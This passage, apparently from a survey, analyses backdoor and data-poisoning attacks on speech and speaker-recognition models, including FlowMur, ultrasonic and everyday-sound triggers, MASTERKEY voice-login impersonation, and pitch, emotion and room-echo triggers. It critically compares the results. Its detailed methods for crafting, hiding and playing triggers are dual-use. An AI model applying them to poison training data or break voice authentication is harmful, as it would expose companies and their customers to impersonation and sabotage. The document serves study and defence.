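Here $D_{sur}$ is the surrogate's training data and $\epsilon$ limits the trigger's amplitude. The algorithm picks a random position for each clip, measures the loss, and adjusts the trigger slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then reduces any value above the limit to the limit. Lan and colleagues went through the data 1,000 times and mixed in recorded background noise so that the trigger would still work in a real room.

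The result is, in effect, a universal adversarial perturbation that pushes almost any clip towards the target word in the unpoisoned surrogate. The attacker hopes the victim model will respond to similar patterns, and then strengthens that response by poisoning.

To hide the trigger, the attacker scales it separately for each clip. A faint noise that would be obvious in a quiet recording can disappear in a loud one. The attacker chooses a signal-to-noise ratio $R$ in decibels and multiplies the trigger by

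$$s = 10^{-R/20} \, \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the clip's total energy. At 30 decibels, the setting in the main experiments, the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the trigger. If one clip has twice the amplitude of another, its trigger is also twice as strong. The attacker adds the scaled triggers at random positions to clips of the target word and leaves the labels alone. The victim then trains normally.

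With 70% of the target word's clips poisoned, or about 7% of the training set, FlowMur's attack success rate was 99.83%. Clean accuracy was 97.24%, compared with 97.15% without an attack. On a dataset of Persian football terms, the success rate was 98.29%. A whistle used as a trigger in the same clean-label way reached only 36.17% on the English words, or 56.65% when its position varied during training. Xin and colleagues had far more success, passing 90% with clean labels at a poisoning rate of about 5%. Differences in the networks or in where the tests placed the whistle may explain part of the gap, but comparing FlowMur with the weaker whistle result probably makes its advantage look larger than it is.

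Twenty volunteers, who knew that some clips might contain triggers, judged whether clips were clean or suspicious. They called FlowMur's clips clean 68% of the time, compared with 78.4% for unaltered clips and under 20% for clips with a whistle. At 20 decibels, where the trigger is stronger, they called FlowMur's clips clean 32% of the time. Making the trigger quieter than the 30-decibel setting began to weaken the attack, so an attacker had little scope to hide it further.

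The experiments also show what the attacker loses with less knowledge or less access. All figures are attack success rates.

| What the attacker lacks | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's architecture (English, large convolutional network) | 99.87% | 99.83% |
| The victim's architecture (Persian, recurrent network) | 91.43% | 78.33% |
| Most of the auxiliary words (English, 30 reduced to 5) | 99.75% | 99.74% |
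| Most of the auxiliary terms (Persian, 14 reduced to 4) | 97.21% | 95.83% |
| Direct access to the input (English, loudspeaker one metre away, quiet room) | 99.83% | 82.67% |
| Direct access to the input (English, same distance, restaurant) | 99.83% | 63.56% |

In the first two rows, the surrogate is either the same type of network as the victim model or a small convolutional network. The largest drop, 13 points for the recurrent network, doesn't seem to come from the mismatch alone, because a larger convolutional surrogate reached 92.57% on the same victim. In the rows on auxiliary data, the victim's vocabulary grew as the attacker's shrank, so these rows don't isolate the effect of either change. In the restaurant, clean accuracy also fell to 72.69%, so part of the loss there comes from noise that would make any model less accurate.

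Even so, not knowing the model usually lowered this attacker's success rate less than having to play the trigger through a loudspeaker. The success rate also fell when the attacker poisoned a smaller share of the target word's clips, though it stayed above 80% when that share was only 10%. The tests didn't include a share of zero, which would have shown how often the trigger misleads a clean model by itself.

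The conditions also favoured the attacker. The auxiliary words came from the same collection as the victim's words, with similar speakers and recording equipment, and all the networks received the same type of spectral features. An attacker who gathered speech elsewhere, or whose victim used the raw waveform, might find the surrogate less useful. The networks were also small classifiers, and Lan and colleagues expected FlowMur to be of limited use against systems that transcribe speech.

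### What clean labels save and cost

FlowMur is a clean-label attack, so its attacker needs no access to labels. This matters most when the attacker supplies audio for labels that others have fixed. Such an attacker could still imitate dirty-label poisoning by saying "stop" with a click when asked for "off", so the main advantage of clean-label clips is that they pass inspection. *Going In Style* (2022) gives an example of such inspection in Common Voice, a public dataset whose volunteers check each recording against its transcript.

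The resulting backdoor is weaker for the same amount of poisoned data. *Going In Style* describes this as the general pattern, and Xin and colleagues also found it. An attacker can compensate by poisoning more clips, using a stronger trigger or choosing better clips to poison.

*Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) tested the last option on models for spoken language understanding, the task of working out what a speaker wants done. Poisoning 10% of the training data gave a success rate of 99.8%. Poisoning only 1.5% gave 99.3% when the poisoned clips were ones that were hard to classify for a proxy model, which plays the same role as a surrogate.

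Hard clips are more useful, probably because learning the trigger can reduce their loss more. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the clip's loss is about 0.01, and learning the trigger can hardly lower it. If the probability is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, leaving much more to reduce. Choosing hard clips lets the attacker poison fewer, but it requires a proxy model and enough data to train it. Huang and colleagues' more recent method, which works on a model's internal features, also needs a network.

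The 1.5% is lower than the 2% that Xin and colleagues needed with dirty labels, but the tasks, models and triggers differ, so the comparison doesn't show that clean-label attacks can work with less poisoned data. A fair test would select the examples to poison in the same way for both kinds of attack.

Clean-label poisoning also limits how much of the data an attacker can poison. A dirty-label attacker can take clips from any class, while a clean-label attacker who alters existing recordings can use only those of the target class. When Lan and colleagues poisoned nearly all of that class, clean accuracy fell sharply because the model saw too few examples of the target word without the trigger. The limit is tighter when there are many classes. FlowMur succeeded 98.2% of the time against a model that identified ten speakers, where one speaker's recordings were roughly a tenth of the data. With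 251 equally represented speakers, one speaker's recordings would be only 0.4% of the data.

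## How does a sound added to a recording work as a trigger?

The simplest trigger is a sound that the attacker mixes into the speech by adding the two waveforms:

$$x'(t) = x(t) + \alpha\,\delta(t - \tau)$$

Here $x$ is the speech, $\delta$ is the trigger, $\tau$ is the time at which the trigger starts, and $\alpha$ sets its volume. Papers often report the volume as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the speech as the signal and the trigger as the noise. In decibels, it is

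$$R = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{speech}}{P_{trigger}}$$

where $P$ is average power. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and each further 10 decibels makes the trigger ten times weaker.

The ratio can understate how noticeable a short trigger is. If a 20-millisecond click has a thousandth of the energy of a one-second clip, the ratio over the whole clip is 30 decibels, which suggests a very faint sound. But all of the click's energy falls within a fiftieth of the clip, so the click is only 13 decibels below the average level of the speech while it plays. Two papers can therefore report the same ratio for triggers that differ a lot in how noticeable they are.

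A trigger's effect on a spectrogram also depends on the speech at the same moment and frequency. In a spectrogram cell where the speech has power $p_x$ and the trigger has power $p_\delta$, the trigger raises the level by about $10\log_{10}(1 + p_\delta/p_x)$ decibels. If the trigger is 30 decibels weaker than the speech, the increase is 0.004 decibels, far too little to learn from. But speech has pauses, and at any moment it leaves many frequencies almost empty. In a cell where the speech is 40 decibels below its usual level, the same trigger has ten times the speech's power and raises the level by about 10 decibels. A faint trigger probably affects the model mainly through these gaps.

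A longer trigger changes more of the spectrogram. With 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, a $d$-millisecond trigger overlaps about $(d + 25)/10$ frames, so a 20-millisecond pulse overlaps four or five. Koffas and colleagues found that the attack success rate of their ultrasonic pulse rose roughly in line with its length. With pulses of 250 milliseconds or more, 20 poisoned clips were enough for a high success rate, while pulses of 80 milliseconds or less worked much better with 80 clips than with 20.

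They also split short pulses into five pieces spread across the clip. Five 4-millisecond pieces touch about 14 frames, although they fill less of each frame than a continuous pulse would. Split pulses worked much better than continuous pulses of the same total length in the smaller of the two convolutional networks.

Position mattered only for short pulses. In the smaller network, the pulse worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped with the spoken word. In the recurrent network, which was harder to backdoor, a continuous pulse worked best at the end.

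Human listeners also notice a loud or long trigger more easily, and speech masks it for them much as it does for the model. An attacker who hides the trigger by turning it down or placing it under a loud word therefore makes it harder for the model to learn. One way around this is to use sounds that people cannot hear or have no reason to notice.

### Tones above human hearing

A recording with $f_s$ samples per second can represent only frequencies below $f_s/2$. A higher tone completes more than half a cycle between samples, so its samples match those of a lower tone. At 16,000 samples per second, for example, a 21 kHz tone gives the same numbers as a 5 kHz tone. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how recording equipment prevents such false tones by filtering the signal before converting it to numbers. A 21 kHz trigger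 therefore cannot normally reach a model through a device that records at 16 kHz. It does get through a device that records at 44.1 kHz, where the limit is 22.05 kHz.

In experiments by Xin and colleagues, a 21 kHz tone mostly failed as a trigger on spoken commands, where its highest success rate was 14.58%, with a convolutional network. On recordings of people eating 20 different foods, it succeeded 99.79% of the time. The paper's description of the set-up gives a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz for the speech and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but its discussion of the results gives 16 kHz for the speech. Only the second version explains the results, because audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain a 21 kHz tone.

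When the trigger doesn't survive, the poisoned clips are just mislabeled. That may be why the tone lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on commands from 92.82% to 90.88%, a larger drop than any of the other four triggers caused.

Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that if the sampling rate is below 42 kHz, the attacker would have to modify the whole training set. They in effect did this in their experiment by converting every clip from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz. The conversion probably also made the attack easier, because it adds samples but no new frequencies, so the pulse was the only sound above 8 kHz in any clip. Speech originally recorded at 44.1 kHz would also have some noise and hissing consonants in that range. The high success rates with 80 or fewer poisoned clips may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be for speech recorded at a high rate.

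An ultrasonic trigger can last as long as the clip without anyone hearing it, although Koffas and colleagues report a faint click at the start when the volume is high. Developers can remove the trigger with a filter that blocks frequencies above the range of human hearing.

### Everyday sounds

People can hear rain, a whistle or a bird call in a recording but seldom find it suspicious. These sounds also have much of their energy below 8 kHz, which ordinary sampling rates preserve. Xin and colleagues added them to about 5% of the training clips (roughly 1,000) and changed those clips' labels. When the trigger lasted the full second, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time for all three sounds on the convolutional network, and between 96% and 100% of the time on the recurrent one.

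Random noise worked at least as well as everyday sounds, succeeding almost 100% of the time, so everyday sounds are not especially easy for a model to learn. Their advantage is that people ignore them and they can occur without the attacker's involvement.

Shorter and quieter versions of the rain also worked. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for a success rate above 90%, and reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1, which cuts the trigger's power to a hundredth, left the rate above 85%. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how loud the rain and the speech were to begin with, as well as on $\alpha$. The published procedure starts every trigger at the first sample of the clip. This makes no difference for a sound as long as the clip, but it means the test of shorter sounds doesn't show whether they would work in the middle of a word.

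A common sound activates the backdoor more often, but Xin and colleagues point out that it is also easier to detect. Suppose the owner of the command classifier tests it on 2,000 recordings, and rain is audible in 40 of them. If the backdoor makes the classifier label all 40 as "off", measured accuracy falls by only about 1.7 percentage points. But an owner who looked at the errors would find more than 30 recordings with rain and the same wrong label. A rarer sound, such as thunder, is less likely to appear in the test but gives the attacker fewer opportunities.

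*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) applies the same idea to transcription, using environmental sounds as triggers for Whisper, a large transformer model that turns speech into text.

### Clicks assigned to particular speakers

Fortier and colleagues tested whether one speaker-identification model could hold many backdoors. They used VoxCeleb2, a collection of recordings from 5,994 people, and ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker-recognition network. They gave each target speaker a different click, from a pen, keyboard, mouse or similar object. For each click, the researchers chose a separate group of speakers, usually 250, added the click to 20% of the group's segments, and relabelled them as the target's. They placed the clicks at random positions because a data supplier doesn't control how the victim will cut recordings into training segments.

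The table compares the digital tests, in which the experimenters added the trigger to audio files. Accuracy without an attack is in brackets.

| Trigger | Task and network | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic pulse (Koffas and colleagues) | Ten words, large convolutional network | Up to 0.6% | Over 99% with the best pulses | 95.85% (95.71%) |
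| Rain (Xin and colleagues) | Ten words, convolutional network | 5% | 99.22% | 92.24% (92.82%) |
| Rain (Xin and colleagues) | Ten words, recurrent network | 5% | 97.74% | 90.78% (92.94%) |
| One click, one target (Fortier and colleagues) | 5,994 speakers, ECAPA-TDNN | 0.85% | 97.49% | 92.14% (92.17%) |
| 20 clicks, 20 targets (Fortier and colleagues) | Same | 16.63% | 75.40% on average | 91.56% (92.17%) |
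| 50 clicks, 50 targets (Fortier and colleagues) | Same | 16.63% | 65.98% on average | 91.05% (92.17%) |

Success fell as the number of targets grew. Each click had about 1,000 poisoned segments in the runs with 1 to 20 targets but only about 400 with 50 targets, so part of the drop from 75% to 66% between 20 and 50 targets may come from having fewer examples per click. Success also varied widely between clicks. With 50 targets, the weakest click succeeded about half the time and the strongest more than 93% of the time.

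The model rarely confused the clicks. Even with 50 of them, it chose another click's target in at most 0.35% of tests. When Fortier and colleagues used a single click for 20 targets, the model chose the intended target in only 5.08% of cases and one of the other 19 in 94.71%. It had learned to respond to the click almost perfectly, but it had no way to tell which target was intended, so it was right about as often as random guessing among the 20 would be.

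The experiments also varied the volume of the clicks. After training at random ratios between −3 and +3 decibels, the single-target attack succeeded 84.83% of the time at −3 decibels and 93.32% at +3. The paper describes the ratio as speech over click, so at −3 decibels the click has twice the energy of the speech, and these figures seem to show that quieter clicks work better. But the paper concludes that louder clicks work better, which is far more plausible, so the experiments probably measured click over speech. Under either definition, even the quietest clicks had half the energy of the speech and were easy to hear, so this attack relies on listeners taking them for background noise.

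### Hidden additions

Other attacks add something that listeners should not notice at all, while keeping it within the frequencies that ordinary devices record. SilentTrig, an attack on speaker identification by Tang, Sun and Xu (2024), uses steganography. A neural network writes the trigger into each recording as a hidden message. Networks of this kind typically train with two aims, to change the recording as little as possible and to let another network recover the message. SilentTrig also uses a two-stage adversarial optimisation to make poisoned recordings sound like the originals. The result has the form

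$$x' = x + r(x)$$

where the added part $r$ depends on the recording. This hides the trigger mainly from the ear. It should also defeat a program that looks for the same waveform in many clips, although the poisoned clips must still share something that the victim model can learn.

Echo hiding, another steganographic method, adds a faint, delayed copy of the speech to itself:

$$x'(t) = x(t) + a\,x(t - d)$$

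With $a = 0.2$, the echo is always 14 decibels quieter than the speech, and it stops when the speaker does. With a delay $d$ of one millisecond, the ear merges the echo with the original sound, and the voice seems slightly coloured at most. But the echo strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, which gives the spectrum a regular ripple with peaks 1,000 Hz apart and about 3.5 decibels above the troughs. A model can learn this pattern, and a noise filter won't necessarily remove it, because the echo consists of speech. A possible drawback is that a reflection from an ordinary surface, such as a table, might resemble the trigger, since sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond.

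*Modulation-Based Backdoors* takes a related approach to speaker recognition. Its triggers are regular variations in amplitude or frequency, which listeners often fail to perceive.

Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, keep the trigger's energy below that of the background noise. They report a trigger-to-noise ratio below −3.54 decibels, so the trigger has at most 44% of the noise's power. Their algorithm finds triggers within the range that phones and laptops can play, and makes them work whatever the speaker says and whenever the trigger starts. In digital tests on wake words and speaker recognition, the attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time.

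A model can detect a trigger weaker than the noise because it processes each frequency band separately. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 8,000 Hz and the trigger is a steady tone with a signal-to-noise ratio of −3.54 decibels. A band 100 Hz wide around the tone contains only an eightieth of the noise, so within that band the tone is about 15 decibels stronger than the noise. The ear also separates frequencies, so a listener might well hear the tone. A ratio below zero is therefore not enough to make a trigger inaudible, and its energy must also be suitably distributed, for example spread thinly over many bands.

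Zhang and colleagues say that their trigger also gets past both learning-based and audio-processing defences. An inaudible trigger doesn't necessarily do this, because a sound that nobody hears can still cause an obvious change in a model's internal features.

### Playing the trigger through the air

In a physical attack, a loudspeaker plays the trigger and the victim's microphone records it along with the speech. The microphone then receives

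$$x'(t) = x(t) + \alpha\,(h * \delta)(t - \tau) + n(t)$$

where $n$ is background noise and $h$ describes the loudspeaker and the room. The operation $*$, called convolution, replaces the trigger with a sum of delayed and weakened copies of itself, one for each path the sound takes to the microphone. A 20-millisecond click may thus arrive with a tail several times its own length.

The attacker also loses control of the signal-to-noise ratio. In open space, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured 79 decibels at 0.2 metres from a loudspeaker and 65 decibels at one metre, a drop that matches this rule. Fortier and colleagues trained their clicks within a 6-decibel range, which therefore covers only a doubling of distance, or less if the speaker's voice varies in loudness. They did no physical tests, and expected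 that recorded clicks might succeed less often.

Koffas and colleagues tested their ultrasonic trigger on a phone with an app that recognised ten words. They used their strongest set-up, 80 poisoned clips and a one-second tone, and ran 15 trials at each of four distances up to 1.5 metres. A laptop and a set of cheap home-cinema loudspeakers could both play the tone, but the backdoor worked reliably only when nobody was speaking, because speech overpowered the tone. With the laptop, the success rate was high only when the phone was right beside it. With the loudspeakers, it was above 80% at distances up to one metre. An attacker with this equipment could make the app register "off" in a quiet room, but could not reliably make it misrecognise what a person said, which was the aim of the digital attack.

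Xin and colleagues made their poisoned examples by recording people talking while cicadas sang outside. These recordings contained the effects of distance and of the microphone, which a sound added by software lacks, so they avoided some of the mismatch between training and use. Xin and colleagues found that the backdoor still had a high success rate in physical tests.

Zhang and colleagues report success above 81.0% in physical tests, about 17 points below their digital result. FlowMur's success rate fell by about the same amount at one metre in a quiet room. The two attacks differ too much for this agreement to mean much, but in both, playing the audio over the air reduced success far more than most of the changes tested in software.

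A group led by Zheng takes a different route to an inaudible trigger in the Silent Manipulator. Like the ultrasonic attack at enrolment, it plays true ultrasound and relies on the microphone's non-linearity to shift it into the range of speech. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to the incoming sound $s$. A real one adds a small term proportional to its square:

$$v = a_1 s + a_2 s^2$$

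If $s$ is the sum of two tones with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, squaring it produces new tones, including one at the difference $f_1 - f_2$. Tones at 40 and 42 kHz are inaudible, but inside the microphone they create a tone at 2 kHz. The filter that prevents false tones then removes the ultrasonic tones and leaves the 2 kHz tone in the recording. This shift in frequency happens before sampling, so the sampling limit does not stop the attack.

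The training data for such an attack need not contain ultrasound. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, the poisoned clips contain an imitation of what the microphone records when ultrasound reaches it. People in the room hear nothing during the attack, but the imitation in the training clips is audible, so someone who listens to the data might notice it. With the method of Koffas and colleagues, the trigger is inaudible both in the room and in the training data.

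The equipment is also harder to get. According to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), ultrasonic attacks need special transducers, and attacks from outside a house need a large and powerful loudspeaker. One system for injecting inaudible voice commands, without any backdoor, worked from 12 feet away. Because of the squared term, halving the ultrasound's amplitude cuts the shifted tone's amplitude to a quarter. The trigger therefore fades with distance twice as fast, in decibels, as ordinary sound, which helps explain why the attack needs so much power.

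### MASTERKEY and speakers absent from training

In speaker verification, the people an attacker wants to impersonate usually enrol after training, so the attacker can't use them as target labels. Fortier and colleagues instead assigned their clicks to training speakers, then tested whether the model would accept an impostor using a click as an enrolled person whose voice resembled the training speaker's. For the model with 20 clicks, they paired each target with the most similar of 1,211 enrolled speakers. Most of these attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

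They then trained another model, using the 20 most similar pairs of training and enrolled speakers as targets and victims. Several attacks now passed 90%, but others still failed. The equal error rate rose only from 2.38% to 2.55%. However, an attacker needs recordings of the victims to choose such pairs, and most enrolled speakers had no close match in the training set.

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* had earlier grouped the training speakers into clusters and given each cluster its own trigger. The attacker doesn't know which cluster resembles the victim, so they have to play every trigger. Guo and colleagues put this at 40 six-second tones, or four minutes of audio, for one login. Fortier and colleagues report that the method did not work on VoxCeleb2.

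MASTERKEY attempts to impersonate anyone with a single trigger of about three seconds. The attacker has no recording of the victim, no knowledge of the victim model and no access to the existing training set. They publish a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model and wait for a company to use it. They then call the company's voice-login service, give a customer's name and play the trigger. The trigger is a complete synthetic sentence, which doesn't need to be mixed with anyone's speech because the attacker supplies the entire recording during the call. The poisoned examples are copies of this sentence, labelled so that every speaker's name is covered.

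A plain tone works badly as a trigger shared by all speakers. When Guo and colleagues assigned the same tone to every speaker, the attack never succeeded on TIMIT, a dataset of 630 speakers. On LibriSpeech, with 921 speakers, it always succeeded, but the equal error rate rose from 7.8% to 23.5%, which would have made the system almost useless. Training pulls the trigger towards every speaker while pushing the speakers apart, the same conflict that Fortier and colleagues met with their shared click.

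Guo and colleagues reduce the conflict by choosing a trigger that starts out close to everyone. A surrogate model converts each of $T$ public speakers' recordings into features, whose average is $c_j$ for speaker $j$. The attacker then looks for the features $e_p$ with the smallest total distance from all of them:

$$e_p = \arg\min_{e} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \lVert e - c_j \rVert$$

This is roughly an average voice. A speech generator produces a sentence in that voice, such as "my voice is my password". The model reacts mainly to the voice, not the words. Five different sentences gave success rates between 98.4% and 100%, and a model poisoned with one sentence also responded to others.

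The attack works on people outside the training data because a large enough set of speakers probably includes someone who sounds like them. With 100 speakers from public data, a new person's similarity to the closest one averaged about 0.5, and with 900 the average passed 0.7. Poisoning data from more speakers therefore made the trigger work on more people. With poisoned data from 200 TIMIT speakers, an attacker could use the trigger to impersonate 245 of 921 LibriSpeech speakers, compared with 862 when the data came from 300 speakers and all 921 when it came from 400.

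The main digital test used six pre-trained models and 310 people not in the training data. The synthetic sentence made up 15% of each training speaker's audio. The last two columns show clean performance.

| Model | Success without poisoning | Success after poisoning | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.75% | 5.67% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.37% | 8.46% |
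| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 6.37% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.83% | 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.56% | 9.63% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but only D-Vector reached it here. Two of the models, including ECAPA, already accepted the trigger more than half the time before any poisoning, and the backdoor raised ECAPA's rate by only about 15 points. The attack was less effective at lower poisoning rates. D-Vector's success rate dropped to zero when the poisoning rate was below 9%. VGG-M's fell as low as 43%, which is no evidence of a backdoor because the trigger succeeded more often against the clean model. In ResNet-50 and AERT, 1% poisoning still gave a success rate of about 40%, well above their clean rates.

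Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the similarity exceeds 0.75. The equal error rate doesn't show how many ordinary impostors would score above 0.75 after poisoning, because it is measured at whichever threshold makes the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates equal. If fine-tuning had made all voices more alike to the model, some of the trigger's success would come from that.

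The poisoning rate is also high for an audible trigger. If the clips are similar in length, someone who plays ten of one speaker's clips has about an 80% chance of hearing the synthetic voice at least once. The synthetic voice sounds like normal speech but may not sound like that speaker.

In physical tests, Guo and colleagues played the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone from 0.2 to 1 metre away. The attack's success rate against four poisoned models was mostly above 80% and hardly depended on distance. A speech-like trigger helps here because loudspeakers and microphones handle speech well.

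Telephone lines distort the trigger more, since they carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Guo and colleagues therefore made the poisoned copies sound as if they had already been through a call, by adding noise, removing frequencies outside that range and reducing the precision of the samples to 6 bits. During the call they played the undistorted version, which the line then distorted. They report a success rate of about 80% with this preparation, although they also give an average of just over 60%. Without the preparation, the rates were clearly lower. They had no telephone login service to test, so they ran the models on the audio that a second phone received. A bank might also check for synthetic speech, but these tests did not include such a check.

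## How does a change to the speech itself work as a trigger?

An added sound is the same in every poisoned clip, apart from its volume and timing. Other attacks leave no such fixed sound behind, because they apply one operation, such as raising the pitch, to every poisoned clip. *Going In Style* puts the difference formally. If $x$ is a clean clip, an additive trigger $\epsilon$ turns it into $x + \epsilon$, while a transformation trigger $S$ turns it into

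$$x' = S(x)$$

The difference between $x'$ and $x$ now depends on what the speaker said and how they said it, so subtracting a clean clip from its poisoned version gives a different waveform for each clip.

What the clips share is easier to see in a spectrogram. Suppose $S$ is a filter that multiplies the strength of each frequency $f$ by $|H(f)|$. Most speech models use a logarithmic scale, on which multiplication becomes addition:

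$$\log|X'(f)| \approx \log|X(f)| + \log|H(f)|$$

The last term is the same for every clip, so the model receives a fixed pattern even though the waveforms differ. Other operations rearrange the sound already in the clip instead of adding a fixed pattern. Raising the pitch moves energy up the spectrogram, and slowing the speech stretches it along the time axis. A network can learn these changes too, if they are rare in clean clips. If many clean clips already have a low pitch, their correct labels conflict with the attacker's, which makes low pitch a poor trigger.

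### Guitar effects, pitch and borrowed voices

*Going In Style* presents JingleBack, an attack that uses software effects designed for electric guitars. Listeners heard clips in each of six styles and tried to name the word. They named it correctly for 95% of unaltered clips.

| Style | Effects | Words recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch raised by ten semitones | 71% |
| 1 | Distortion | 80% |
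| 2 | Chorus | 89% |
| 3 | Higher pitch, distortion and chorus | 45% |
| 4 | Chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86% |
| 5 | More volume, fewer low frequencies and a phaser | 86% |

Raising the pitch by ten semitones multiplies every frequency by $2^{10/12} \approx 1.78$, which takes a voice from 120 Hz to about 214 Hz. Chorus adds a delayed copy of the speech, using the same formula as the hidden echo described earlier, but the delay is 10 milliseconds and the copy is far stronger. A phaser blocks a set of frequencies that drifts over time.

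The best attack succeeded 96% of the time on a classifier of thirty words, with at most 1% of the training data poisoned. With dirty labels, three of the styles succeeded more than 50% of the time on the large convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 40 clips. With clean labels, only styles 3 and 5 worked. Adding effects did not reliably help, since the plain pitch shift beat style 4, which has three effects, when the labels were clean.

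Styles 0 and 3 made even unpoisoned models misclassify about 70% of clips on average, so some of the disruption doesn't depend on a backdoor. The wrong label can be any word, not just the attacker's target, so this isn't a 70% attack success rate. But a model that already fails to recognise the original word has less to unlearn.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, wanted changes that a listener would accept as ordinary speech. Their pitch attack, PBSM, raises the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, then inserts a short high-pitched signal in the loudest stretch, where the speech helps to mask it. The inserted signal makes PBSM partly an additive attack. With 1% of the clips poisoned, it succeeded 90% to 97% of the time across four networks and two vocabularies.

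The higher pitch accounts for most of this, but not all. Without the inserted signal, the ten-word success rates were 73% to 86%. Success also depended heavily on the size of the pitch shift. A shift of one semitone, about 6% in frequency, gave success rates of 5% on the recurrent network and 34% to 38% on the others, while seven semitones gave 82% to 89%. A small shift is hard to learn, probably because voices in the clean data differ by much more than one semitone.

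Cai and colleagues' second attack, VSVC, changes timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same word at the same pitch. It uses voice conversion software, which keeps the words of a recording but makes it sound as if another person had spoken them. The attack converts 1% of the training clips to one chosen voice and relabels them. It succeeded between 92% and 99.6% of the time. Yao and colleagues credit a group led by Ye with introducing timbre as a trigger.

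VSVC can also plant several backdoors in one model, with a different voice for each target word. If two of the voices are alike, similar clips carry different labels, and one trigger can set off another's backdoor. To avoid this, the attacker measures the distances between candidate voices, takes the two furthest apart, and keeps adding the voice furthest from those already chosen. With three voices chosen this way, attack success rates ranged from 93% to 98%, compared with 88% to 92% for voices picked at random.

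Cai and colleagues also tested clean-label attacks, which needed 9% of the data poisoned to reach average success rates of 81% with PBSM and 73% with VSVC. In a ten-word dataset, 9% is nearly every clip of the target word, so the attacker would have to supply almost the whole class.

### Emotion and rhythm

Speakers can also make the change themselves as they talk. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used emotional tone to backdoor speaker identification without processing any audio. They started from datasets in which the same people speak in several emotions. For the trigger "sad", they removed the target speaker's sad recordings and relabelled other people's sad recordings as the target. To reach a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, they deleted sad recordings until the right share remained. Another attack, EmoAttack, instead uses voice conversion to change the emotion of existing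 recordings.

The attack worked best on ECAPA-TDNN, the network that Fortier and colleagues attacked with clicks. It succeeded 82% to 95% of the time on ten English speakers and 86% to 99% on ten Mandarin speakers, depending on the emotion and the target's gender. It worked less well on the older x-vector network, where success in English was 52% to 76%. Halving the poisoning rate to 5% lowered success, to 45% in one case.

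Sad and neutral speech made the best triggers on these datasets. A neutral tone would be impractical, though, because most people speak that way most of the time. A system with this backdoor would identify nearly everyone as the target speaker, and its owner would notice within minutes. The reported clean accuracy of at least 86.4% does not reflect this problem, because the clean test set contains only recordings without the trigger emotion. The deletions also seem to have left no correctly labelled examples of that emotion in the training data. An attacker who could add recordings but not delete any would face more contradictory examples and probably do worse.

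Rhythm attacks change the timing of speech. Wen and colleagues list one called RSRT, which Yao and colleagues describe as partly based on a neural network. A later attack, Speed Master, plays recordings faster or slower. When Xiong and colleagues tested it on speaker identification at 0.8 times normal speed, it succeeded between 93% and 99.9% of the time. People's natural speaking rates vary by more than this, so the models may have learned some trace of the processing rather than slowness itself. Testing the models on recordings of people who naturally speak slowly would settle the question and show how often the backdoor is triggered by accident.

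### Speech regenerated from its transcript

The SPBA attack by Yao and colleagues keeps only the words of the original recording. A transcription model turns the clip into text. A speech language model, which generates speech the way a text model generates text, then turns the text back into speech that imitates a short reference recording. If the speaker in the reference sounds angry, the new clip does too. The attacker can produce a new trigger by changing the reference, without building another transformation.

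Yao and colleagues used up to five triggers in one model: a particular woman's voice, a particular man's voice, and angry, sad and happy speech. With ordinary training, the attacks succeeded between 96% and 99% of the time on both command recognition and speaker recognition. With the rebalanced loss described earlier, the success rate rose to between 99.2% and 99.95%.

They also used the audio-language model Qwen-Audio as a judge to check whether the generated clips had the intended properties. Its scores were about 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 for recognising the emotions, but only about 0.74 to 0.75 for matching the voices. The voice triggers worked anyway, so a faithful imitation doesn't seem to be necessary. All the triggered clips came from the same generator, so the backdoored models may partly have learned to recognise its output. Testing them on neutral synthetic speech in an unrelated voice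 could show whether they did.

Angry and happy speech needed the fewest poisoned clips to work as triggers in SPBA, but happy speech was among the weakest triggers in EmoBack. The training data may explain the difference. Most recordings in the SPBA experiments were neutral, so strong emotion stood out. EmoBack's datasets contained every emotion in similar amounts, and Schoof and colleagues suspect that the models confused happiness with surprise.

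### A room as the trigger

Most of these attacks do not work on another person's live speech, because the attacker must process the audio before it reaches the model. This limit matters little to an impostor, who can prepare a recording in advance. Some triggers need no processing. An actor can produce an emotion without software, and *You Are the Trigger* uses one person's ordinary voice as the trigger.

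TrojanRoom, the attack that Chen and colleagues describe, lets the room do the processing. The room's impulse response $h$, the pattern of echoes that follows a very short sound, acts on the speech through the same convolution that distorts a trigger played over the air:

$$x'(t) = (h * x)(t)$$

In TrojanRoom this distortion is the trigger, and the attacker activates it by talking.

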